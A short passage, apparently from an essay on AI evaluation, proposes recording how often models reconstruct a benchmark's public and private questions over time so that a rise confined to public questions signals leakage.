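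Reconstruction tests would be more useful as a baseline. Before publishing a benchmark, developers could record how often models reconstruct its questions, then repeat the test on later models with both the public questions and those kept private. Better models would probably reconstruct more of both, so a rise confined to the public questions would be evidence of leakage.
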